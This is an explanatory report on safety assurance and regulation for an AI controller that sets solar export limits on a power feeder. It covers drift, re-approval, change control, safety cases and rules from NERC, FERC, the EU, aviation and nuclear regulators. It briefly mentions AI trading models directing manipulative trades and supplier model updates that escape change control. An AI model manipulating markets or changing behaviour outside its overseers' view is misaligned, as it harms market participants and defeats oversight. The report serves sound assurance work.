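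Much of the work was on the data. The machine produced readings under about 650 labels, some of which mixed up depth and elevation. Daily progress reports were too imprecise to show when the machine was digging, so the researchers had to work that out from the sensor readings. For one cable, the report covered nearly three hours, but digging began many minutes after the stated start. A feeder controller would have similar problems if a technician renamed a meter or changed its units, even if nobody changed the model.

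Scaramuzza and Tamburri trained a model on the cables buried so far and tested it on the next one, so it never used future data. They repeated this as conditions changed across 42 cables, then applied the method to 11 cables at a second site with harder soil. The main relationships held there, but very dense sand appeared to reduce the risk of harmful loads. Closer inspection showed that this was a coincidence in the data. They believe a less transparent model would have learned the false pattern without anyone noticing.

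The operators' skill also distorted the records. Experts expected faster digging to cause harmful loads, but the data showed no consistent effect. Scaramuzza and Tamburri suggest that crews sped up only when conditions were easy, or adjusted the water jets first. A model trained on such records could wrongly predict that faster digging is harmless. Similarly, a feeder controller could be trained to treat high limits as safe because operators had allowed them only on safe days.

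The study estimates that the model's advice would cut unproductive time by 11%, but the estimate comes from replaying the advice against old records, and the researchers call for a live trial. They also leave drift detection and automatic retraining triggers to future work. Even a carefully built model with simple rules may therefore be deployed without the monitoring it needs.

### Which changes call for re-approval

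NERC already calls for a new review after a "qualified change" to a large load on the grid. For an AI controller, the utility has to decide which evidence each change affects.

| Change | Example on the feeder | Evidence that no longer applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retrains the network | Its operating record and any proofs about it | Simulator tests, shadow running and a small release |
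| Data | A technician replaces the far-end meter | The filter's margin and the drift chart's normal values | Comparison with the inverters' readings |
| Plant | Ten more homes add solar panels | The simulator's validation and the fallback limit | Measurements on a sunny day |
| Supplier | The supplier moves the model to another cloud service | Response times and promises about updates | Timing tests and a fallback drill |
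| Authority | The controller may now also move the tap changer | Nearly everything | All stages, starting with the simulator |

A new meter may void the tests of the filter even if the network stays the same.

Some models change too often for this procedure. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves in buildings that learns every night on the device, inside a built-in safety envelope. Nobody could review 365 versions a year by hand. An operator could instead approve the envelope and the learning procedure, and require each new version to pass automatic tests before it takes over. The feeder's 100-hour simulator test would take only an hour on 100 computers. But no version would have more than a day's operating record, so nightly learning is reasonable only if the envelope keeps the street safe whatever the model does.

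Small changes can also add up. If each update may move the export limit by up to 0.1 kilowatts from the previous version without review, thirty updates could move it by 3 kilowatts. The utility should compare each new version with the last one it fully approved.

### Whether CIP-010 would notice a model update

Grid companies in North America must already control changes to their most important computer systems under a NERC cybersecurity standard, CIP-010. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the records the standard requires. The text of the standard largely supports this.

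The current version, CIP-010-4, requires a company to keep a *baseline* for each covered system. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source applications with their versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change that departs from this list, and check that security controls such as access restrictions still work. Whether the company notices a model update depends on how the update arrives:

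- If the supplier installs a new version of the whole program, the baseline changes and the company must authorise it.
- If the supplier replaces only the file of model parameters and leaves the version number alone, the list doesn't clearly cover the change.
- If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, nothing on the company's own system need change.

Even in the first case, the required tests are about cybersecurity. A retrained model could pass them all and still recommend dangerous switching.

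The next version could widen the gap. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) removes the baseline list and requires authorisation for changes that alter the behaviour of cybersecurity controls. A new model that sets different export limits but does not affect those controls would not need authorisation. Companies would still have to verify who supplied new software and that nobody had tampered with it before installing it, where the supplier provides a way to do so. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the new version, which NERC designed partly for virtual machines that can move between servers. The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though companies may adopt it earlier.

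The solar feeder would probably fall outside both versions. For distribution companies, CIP-010 covers only certain equipment that protects or restores the wider grid, such as automatic schemes that can disconnect at least 300 megawatts of customer demand. A system that limits solar exports isn't on that list, even if copies of it could together remove more than 300 megawatts of power.

Another standard, CIP-015-1, uses a *behavioural* baseline to monitor network security, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains. This might help a company notice that a controller was contacting an unfamiliar computer, but it would not reveal that the controller was setting higher limits over its usual connection.

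For now, a utility has to get notice of model updates through its contract. CISA recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and that operators control when AI features are on. The utility could also demand notice of every update and the right to keep the old version. It can check for unannounced updates by giving the feeder controller the same 1,000 test inputs every night. If the controller always gives the same answer to the same input, any different answer means something has changed. With a language-model agent, whose answers can vary, this check would take many repeated runs.

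### Monitoring detects harm only after it starts

Critics of "release and monitor" can point out that by the time a monitor detects an overvoltage, it is too late to prevent it. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Cloudflare's automated test detected its faulty file three minutes after the first customer errors, but by then the file had spread across the network.

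Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect before somebody stops it. Suppose an update causes overvoltages as soon as it is installed, and the utility takes 15 minutes to detect and reverse it. The update would affect 20,000 homes if it went to all 1,000 feeders at once, but only 200 if it went to ten feeders first. A fault that appears only on quiet holidays could still go undetected if every stage takes place in an ordinary week, so updates that matter for safety need longer stages or tests that simulate holidays.

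Monitoring can also reveal a slowly growing danger before it causes harm. The drift chart would show the corroding joint while the voltage was still within its band, and a rise in blocked limits would reveal a worse controller while the filter was still catching most of its mistakes.

The objection is strongest for harm that is sudden and widespread. A fallback that takes a minute would have been too slow to stop Spain's 27-second cascade. The utility would need a limit enforced outside the controllers, and tested before the rollout, to protect against thousands of feeders cutting their exports at once.

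## Safety cases: joining the evidence into one argument

After a year on ten feeders, the utility would have filter tests, fallback drills, voltage logs and a simulator compared with a real street. A regulator who received these as separate reports could easily miss a gap between them. A *safety case* joins the evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

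### The parts of a safety case

A safety case for the feeder controller would contain:

- a *top claim*, for example that the controller is acceptably safe on 1,000 feeders;
- the *context*, which says which software version and feeders the claim covers and what "acceptably safe" means;
- *sub-claims*, which divide the top claim into statements small enough to check, such as that the fallback works;
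- *evidence* for each sub-claim, such as test results, proofs and operating records;
- *assumptions*, which the argument takes as true without supporting them;
- *defeaters*, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines as doubts and objections that challenge a claim, an argument or the evidence.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The evidence usually makes the main claim more likely without proving it, so searching for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) matters as much as the evidence.

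*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Suppose the utility claims, based on its log, that the controller caused no overvoltages in a year. A customer's own recording of an overvoltage would *rebut* the claim, because it is evidence that the claim is false. If engineers found that the far-end meter's reading had been frozen all year, that would *undercut* the claim, because the log would no longer be a reason to believe it, though it might still be true.

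Hawkins works through a small safety case for an insulin pump. In the first draft, the developers argue that the pump is safe because they have dealt with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. But some patients had reacted to the materials in earlier pumps, so a pump could pass every test in the draft and still harm someone. The developers add the missing hazard and set up a way for users to report new ones. In general, developers can answer a challenge to a safety case by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence, controlling how people use the system, or monitoring it in operation.

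### From Piper Alpha to autonomous products

Hawkins traces safety cases to the inquiries that followed several British disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974. The best known is the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 men. According to a UK government memorandum, 1992 regulations required the owners and operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to HSE. Operating an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence. These rules therefore place the burden of proof on the operator before the installation starts operating, unlike section 40 of the 1974 Act.

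Safety cases have since spread to railways, aircraft, medical devices and cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires a safety case. The standard covers the whole product and leaves the developer to justify what level of risk is acceptable.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Engineers at the University of York adapted the practice to machine learning. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case. Developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

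| Stage | What AMLAS asks for | On the solar feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The share of the system's safety that depends on the model | The controller may propose ten unsafe limits a year, because a filter checks each one |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and for coping with varied conditions | The same rate on quiet holidays, in storms and with missing readings |
| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, with some set aside for verification | Records with enough sunny days of low demand |
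| 4. Learning | A model that passes the developers' own tests, and a log of their decisions | Reasons for choosing this version over others |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests or proofs, using data the developers have not seen | Secret scenarios from an outside team |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the real system, a list of expected errors with a response to each, and monitoring | Hardware tests, shadow running, the filter and the drift chart |

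Stage 2 is often the hardest to get right. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must find each stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. Developers usually score such models with a single figure that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, so they have to show that a good score guarantees the car meets this requirement. Similarly, for the feeder, a controller's average error in kilowatts would be a poor substitute for a count of its unsafe limits.

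The original method mainly concerns models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A feeder controller might instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, which generates data during training. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the datasets in stage 3 with plans for training, internal testing and verification. They also judge sequences of actions instead of single ones, which would catch a controller that swings between two acceptable limits.

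The example of a simulated delivery vehicle also shows how easily a requirement can be misworded. One requirement says that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle on any mission "with probability of 0.1". This presumably means at most one collision in ten missions, but someone reading it literally could accept collisions in nine missions out of ten.

AMLAS might not catch such an error, because it assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and covers only the learned component. Its users have to justify the requirements in a wider safety case. The method also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. The other uses that Paterson and colleagues describe include advice on treating sepsis and a wildfire alert system, but not the control of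 a power grid.

### A safety case for the solar feeder

Suppose the utility wants the controller to act alone within fixed limits on 1,000 feeders. The limits are a ceiling of 10 kilowatts per home, the voltage filter and a fallback of 1.5 kilowatts.

The top claim is that this arrangement is acceptably safe. The context defines that as fewer than one overvoltage longer than five minutes per feeder in ten years, and no blackout if every copy cuts exports at once.

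| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The controller proposes at most ten unsafe limits a year on each feeder | The filter's log from a year on ten feeders | The year contained no unusual holiday |
| The filter passes fewer than one unsafe limit in 100 | It blocked 300 in a row in the simulator | The controller's real mistakes differ from the simulated ones |
| The voltage readings are accurate to 0.5%, or the feeder goes to its fallback | Sensor-fault tests on real hardware | The meter drifts too slowly for the tests to notice |
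| The fallback is safe and starts when needed | A calculation for cable resistances up to 0.14 ohms, and 300 successful drills | More homes on the street add solar panels |
| A simultaneous cut does not black out the wider grid | At most 200 megawatts would disappear, and the grid keeps 3,000 in reserve | Other utilities run the same controller |
| The version in use is the one the utility tested | The supplier's contract and a nightly check with 1,000 fixed inputs | An update changes only the answers to other inputs |

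The claim about the wider grid is the simplest to support, because it depends on multiplication and not on how the neural network behaves. But it could fail even if this utility made no mistake. If sixteen utilities of the same size each installed the controller, each could show that removing its own 200 megawatts was harmless, but together they could remove 3,200.

The table also has no sub-claim covering an overheated transformer or a voltage below 0.95 after a sudden cut in exports. The utility could prove all six sub-claims and still burn out a transformer, just as the insulin pump could pass every test in its first draft and still cause an allergic reaction.

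The context needs the same scrutiny as the claims. A storm like the one in the test plan could raise the voltage at the far end from 1.04, the most the filter allows, to 1.08 for up to five minutes. With five such storms a year, the street could have fifty times as many overvoltages as the top claim permits, and the five-minute rule would exclude them all. The utility would have to show that short overvoltages do no harm, or install a faster protective device.

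### The weakest link

If there are ten unsafe proposals a year and the filter misses one in 100, on average one will get through every ten years. The top claim allows only one overvoltage in ten years, so this leaves no room for overvoltages from other causes.

Of the other causes, the most worrying is a far-end meter that reads too low. Suppose each meter develops this fault once in 20 years, reads 0.02 low, and goes unnoticed for 20 sunny days. The filter would let the true voltage reach 1.06 on each of those days. That averages one overvoltage a year, which is ten times the allowed rate.

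A faulty meter would also weaken several pieces of evidence at once. The controller's clean year, the filter's log and the record of near misses all depend on the same readings, so they are not three independent reasons for confidence.

The utility could repair the argument by comparing the meter's readings with those from the homes' inverters. If this comparison catches 19 out of 20 meter faults before they do harm, the remaining faults would cause only 0.05 overvoltages a year. The filter would then have to miss no more than one unsafe limit in 200, and 600 successful tests in a row would support the claim that it does. Both improvements would cost the utility little. The assumption that meters fail only once in 20 years is harder to support, because ordinary fault records leave out slow drift that nobody noticed. Somebody would have to check a large sample of meters against a calibrated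 instrument.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

The people who write a safety case usually want the regulator to accept it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of the practice, defines a safety case in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) as an argument for why a system is safe. Someone writing such an argument may look for support and overlook faults. At the utility, for example, engineers might report 300 blocked limits without asking whether the meter was right. Leveson also complains, in Hawkins's summary, that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when changes are expensive, and that they treat it as a document to complete instead of a way to find problems.

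These complaints gained weight after the fatal loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to warn of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe.

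But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, so his finding is stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general. In a reply to Leveson on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson also disputes her suggestion that companies favour safety cases for commercial reasons.

One remedy is to make looking for faults in the argument part of writing the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter form of safety case, calls for a search for defeaters (reasons the argument may be wrong) and for written counter-cases. The utility could give a second team the same evidence and ask it to argue that the controller is unsafe. Hawkins wants developers to challenge each level of the argument before they build the next, while they can still change the design. Reviewers from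 outside the project then look for unstated assumptions and for evidence from elsewhere, such as meter faults at other utilities.

This may reduce the bias without removing it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research which found that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Reviewers can also share the writers' blind spots, especially if the utility chooses and pays the reviewers. A regulator could test reviewers much as the utility tests its operators, by planting known errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many they find.

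Reviewers also need to know why a doubt was dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record for each doubt that includes why it was raised, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect. For the shared meter, the record might show that the controller and the filter use the same readings, that the inverters' readings are independent of the meter, and that a fault would undercut three pieces of evidence. If the utility later connected the inverters to the same faulty data system, a reviewer could see at once that the doubt applied again.

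### Why a single confidence figure can mislead

A regulator might want a single number for confidence in the whole case. Suppose engineers are 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74%. If at most one can be false, it is 70%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. To choose among these figures, the engineers would have to know how their possible mistakes are related, which is harder to judge than any one sub-claim. None of the figures accounts for the missing transformer hazard.

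NASA (2016) reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety-case arguments and found little evidence that the methods give trustworthy results. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate the confidence figures to make a weak argument look rigorous.

A simpler measure counts how many defeaters, or doubts about the argument, the safety case's authors have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that resolving more doubts should increase confidence, but that the method does not define by how much. A case with 19 of 20 doubts resolved would score well even if the remaining doubt was about the shared meter. An author could also improve the score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them.

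Individual sub-claims can still be given numbers despite these problems. For example, the rule of three gives 300 blocked limits a clear meaning if its conditions hold. For the case as a whole, the regulator would learn more from a list of unresolved doubts, with the worst consequence of each, than from a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how Assurance 2.0 requires a safety case's authors to defeat each doubt, reduce its effect or openly accept what remains. The case fails if they cannot remove or reduce a significant doubt.

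### Safety cases for AI systems that keep changing

Traditional safety cases suit equipment that stays much the same between reviews. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI fits this pattern badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model in ways the owner can't control. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against, so the safety case becomes an argument that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces.

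The feeder controller avoids some of these problems because it has a single output and the voltage band defines an unsafe result. The agent that handles voltage complaints has all of them. Its safety case would be stronger if it mainly made claims about the agent's permissions. It could instead claim that the agent makes no more mistakes than the utility's engineers, but the utility may never have measured how many they make.

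Lee and colleagues also describe how organisations could manage safety cases. Developers would use software that updates the safety case with new test and monitoring results, government bodies or accredited outsiders would check it, and a registry would store the accepted versions. The registry could show that sixteen utilities had installed the same controller, which no single utility could find out alone. The approach is still at an early stage, and the paper's case study is a system for assessing government tenders, where mistakes don't directly affect physical equipment.

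Joining different kinds of evidence is also still a research problem, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. The paper recommends a written contract for each component that states the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. Suppose the filter's contract assumes a meter accurate to 0.5%, but a technician installs a replacement whose contract guarantees only 1%. Each device could pass its own tests, yet the voltage could reach 1.055. Comparing the two contracts would reveal the mismatch before it caused an overvoltage. The paper also recommends that components report when a value is unknown, so a meter with a frozen sensor should send "unknown" instead of its last reading.

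A safety case can also become wrong when nobody has changed the software. Paterson and colleagues describe new hazards that emerged once an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The developers had not listed this hazard during design and had to revise their analysis.

The utility therefore has to connect its monitoring to the safety case. If the drift chart raises an alarm, engineers should look up every sub-claim that depends on the cable's resistance. Hawkins notes that a company may have to restrict or stop a system while it investigates. Here, the feeder could run on its fallback limit until someone measures the cable.

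### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence "poor", although all three work at York, which helped develop the practice. They describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Comparing accident rates before and after a new rule would not settle the question either, because after a disaster like Piper Alpha, companies are likely to change equipment and training as well.

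Habli and colleagues argue that safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money. Some engineers prefer detailed, prescriptive standards, which are easier to check but work best when an industry already knows what good practice is. The power industry mostly doesn't know this for learned controllers on a grid, so a regulator has a stronger reason to ask for an explicit argument. The regulator could still prescribe the parts that engineers understand well, such as fault recorders and fallback drills.

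The main benefit of a safety case may be that writing it forces engineers to understand their system. Habli and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason to study how people work before automating the task. If so, a utility that had software write the whole case could lose much of the benefit, even if the document looked better.

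## What current rules and standards require

Most places do not require a utility to write a safety case for its feeder controller. Regulators wrote most binding grid rules to cover people, power stations and conventional software, and most of what they have published about AI on the grid is advice. Aviation and nuclear regulators require much more before a new system starts work.

### The nine-agency guidance

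On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published guidance that covers all critical infrastructure. The guidance is not binding, and no agency checks whether operators follow it.

Under the guidance, operators should first consider whether an established tool would do the job as well as AI. If they still want AI, they should test it on equipment built for testing, where rough tests can be repeated quickly, and then on more realistic systems, including hardware-in-the-loop setups. Only after "sufficient testing" should they move the AI to the live system for more tests. The agencies don't say how much testing is sufficient, so a utility could claim to have followed this advice after simulating one sunny week or after testing its voltage filter on 300 unsafe limits.

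Operators should limit how much AI actively controls the live system without a human in the loop. They should be able to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and decide in advance how poor the AI's outputs must be before they do so. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a standing connection back in. This works well for a forecast, but a feeder controller has to send its limits back, so the utility would have to protect that route separately.

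CISA's strongest warning is about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. The agencies say this is because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They don't define a safety decision. The agent that handles voltage complaints would surely be making one if it raised a street's export limit. Lowering the limit might count too, since a sudden cut in exports can take the voltage below 0.95. Diagnosing a bad cable for an engineer to check probably would not.

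The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that international AI standards mostly suit office computing. The three standards documents they recommend all cover cybersecurity, so the utility could not use them to determine how often a neural network is allowed to set a dangerous limit.

An example in the guidance has the same weakness as many pilots. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in overall equipment effectiveness. False alarms need only be "rare". The only risk listed in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a model that misses a failing generator could do far more harm.

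### What binds grid companies in North America

NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that own and run the bulk power system, meaning the large power stations and the transmission grid. FERC approves the standards, and companies that break them can face large penalties. Most of the standards apply regardless of which tools a company uses. For example, PER-003 requires grid operators to staff real-time control positions with NERC-certified people, but a model that advises them needs no certificate.

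The cybersecurity standards come closest to covering AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) lists three that apply when an AI system interacts with operational technology, covering the boundary of the control network, the security of each system and changes to its configuration. A company has to show auditors who can access the system and how the company authorises changes, but not that the model makes good decisions. Ampyx Cyber warns that CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, may not even cover changes to the model.

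Some people in the industry want to give AI agents the kind of access to control systems that staff get under CIP-004 only after a background check and training. A February 2026 commentary on Energy Central argues that the standard should never treat an agent as a person, because nobody can audit a language model conclusively or be sure that a fault won't return in a slightly different form. The argument is strong for an agent with broad access but weaker for a model whose every command has to pass a simple, fixed check, since the utility can test the check.

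NERC addressed AI directly in a 2024 white paper on its use in real-time operations, which describes benefits and risks for control rooms but adds no requirements. NERC has gone further on other equipment. In February 2026, FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* made some modelling duties mandatory, almost ten years after the first disturbance NERC analysed. Patel reports that NERC's proposed standards for data centres are now before FERC. Both sets of standards followed large, unexpected losses of generation or load, but no comparable event has led to standards for AI controllers.

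### FERC's guidance on AI in energy trading

FERC's first compliance guidance on AI, published on 19 November 2026 in its enforcement office's annual report, covers companies that use AI to trade power and gas. According to the law firm Baker Botts' article *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a company remains responsible for manipulative trades even if an AI model directed them. The guidance recommends practices, but the rule against manipulation is binding.

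FERC recommends that companies regularly audit their AI's trading strategies and test them on past market data. It also recommends that they train their models to avoid manipulation and keep the prompts and instructions they used. Baker Botts notes that these records may fall under existing rules on keeping trade data, which in some cases require companies to keep the data for five years. Investigators could then use the records to work out what a company intended.

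This evidence is useful for judging intent but of little use for judging physical safety. A program that makes thousands of home batteries switch at the same price could pass every manipulation audit and still disturb the grid. Tests on past prices would not reveal this problem, for the same reason that replayed voltage readings could not fully test the feeder controller.

According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI, rather than a person, makes a decision that violates a reliability standard. FERC's position on trading suggests that blaming the model would be a poor defence.

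### American states

The solar feeder is on a distribution network, which state commissions regulate. As of August 2026, no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's commission had asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI for forecasting, procurement and planning. On 17 September, New York's regulators began auditing how utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). An audit can show regulators where the models are, which they need to know before they can set requirements, but it doesn't tell a utility what evidence to collect before installing another one.

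Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the state's power to limit private use of computers. But when AI wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, the act requires the company that deploys the AI to write a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan written to meet federal requirements is also sufficient.

The Montana law binds companies but requires very little evidence. A company writes the policy after deploying the system, and no regulator has to approve it. The utility with the solar feeder could switch on the controller across a thousand streets and then write a policy promising regular reviews, without having to show that the fallback worked on the first day.

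A 2023 executive order led federal agencies to impose safety and security requirements on AI in critical infrastructure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A June 2026 order focuses instead on defending infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, Mondaq reports.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest binding law on AI in infrastructure. The uses it classes as high-risk include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

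Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system. Under the Act as adopted, a provider must:

- identify foreseeable risks and reduce them;
- use training and test data that suit the intended purpose;
- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it;
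- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and tell users what that level is;
- monitor the system once it is in use.

The *deployer*, here the utility, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so "appropriate" could mean one dangerous export limit in a million or one in ten thousand. Providers must show that they comply, but for infrastructure they assess this themselves, without an outside body's approval. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines.

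It is also unclear whether the feeder controller is a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which an overvoltage might do. But its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A neural network that filtered out unsafe export limits would fit this description better than the controller that proposed them. A supplier could argue that its controller only optimises exports, and so avoid the duties for the part of the system most likely to make a mistake.

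The rule on updates is more helpful. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A supplier could define in advance how far retraining may move the controller's export limits and which tests each version must pass. Under the Act, the supplier would choose those bounds.

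Providers must report serious incidents, including any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, for which the deadline is two days. An hour-long blackout might not be irreversible, but providers would still have to report it if it seriously harmed people or property. Near misses don't have to be reported, so a regulator might not learn how often a filter had prevented a blackout.

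### Guidance in Britain and plans in China

In 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks energy companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and to match their precautions to the risk. The guidance adds no legal duties, so companies largely decide what evidence is enough.

Regulations from 2002 still apply when a learned controller manages the voltage. They require network companies to keep a 230-volt supply between about 216 and 253 volts, a wider range than the example feeder's. If the controller pushed a street to 260 volts, the company would be responsible. The regulations don't require the company to prove beforehand that this won't happen, but general safety law requires it to take reasonably practicable precautions.

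China's main policy on AI in critical infrastructure promotes its use. In September 2025, its planning commission and energy administration set targets for 2027 that include putting at least five specialised large models into deep use in industries such as power grids, generation, coal, oil and gas, and completing at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy. The intended uses include decision support and control for large grids. These targets measure adoption, so China could meet them without knowing how often the models fail. Binding Chinese rules on power control systems, revised in 2024, deal mainly with cybersecurity, such as separating control networks from other networks.

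### Approval before use in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that a design is safe before the aircraft enters service. For large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely unlikely, and engineers usually aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. A feeder controller held to that rate could make at most one dangerous decision in 12 billion. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

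Established methods for approving aircraft software require engineers to trace code back to written requirements. Engineers cannot do this for a neural network because no individual parameter corresponds to a requirement. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed specifications to address this problem. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them as part of a team, but does not yet cover more autonomous AI.

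EASA's approach, *learning assurance*, replaces part of the missing chain from requirement to code. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will work, shows that the data represent those conditions, and documents how training and testing produced the final model. For the feeder, the conditions would include a quiet, sunny holiday. If the utility had no data from such days, it would have to collect some or keep the controller off on those days.

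In 2019, two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, formed a joint group to write a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which describes a process for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Like EASA's proposals, the standard suits a model that stays fixed after approval much better than one that is retrained every night.

Applying the full aviation process to a controller for 20 homes would be far too expensive. The comparison with aviation makes more sense if 40,000 feeders share one controller, because the cost of approving it is spread across all of them and a common failure could black out a region.

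### Approval and common-cause failure in nuclear power

In the United States, a nuclear plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC described four levels of use. At the first two, AI informs or supports human decisions. At the third, AI makes decisions under human supervision, and at the fourth it is fully autonomous. The plan prepares NRC staff to review AI but doesn't approve any particular use. In 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts also published non-binding principles for AI.

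The older rules are more demanding. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant may make some changes without NRC approval, but not if a change would, for example, make an accident more than minimally more likely or allow a malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated. This test would suit the feeder controller well. A utility could replace a meter with an identical one without approval, but it would need approval for an update that could make 1,000 feeders cut their exports together, unless it had already studied that result.

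Since 1993, NRC policy has also required applicants to consider a software fault that disables several copies of a digital protection system at once. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant needs a different means of protection that is unlikely to share the fault. None of the grid rules described above requires this of AI controllers.

A drawback of the nuclear approach is that plants have often kept old analogue equipment rather than seek approval for digital replacements. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, so the details may change.

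### What the functional-safety standards add

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), contains little about machine learning. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but gives no method for showing that a neural network is safe.

A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, starts to fill the gap. *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, from the US standards institute ANSI, describes three situations that the report covers: AI is part of a safety function, a non-AI safety function protects equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to develop a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 itself sorts uses of AI into four groups.

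| Role of the AI | On the solar feeder |
|---|---|
| A: part of a safety function | A neural network is the voltage filter |
| B: used to develop a safety function | A language model writes the filter's code |
| C: outside the safety function but able to affect it | A learned controller proposes limits that a conventional filter checks |
| D: kept apart from the safety function | A model forecasts customers' bills |

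The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows which methods would be enough. A small decision tree that people can read in full might be Class I, and a large language model would probably be Class III.

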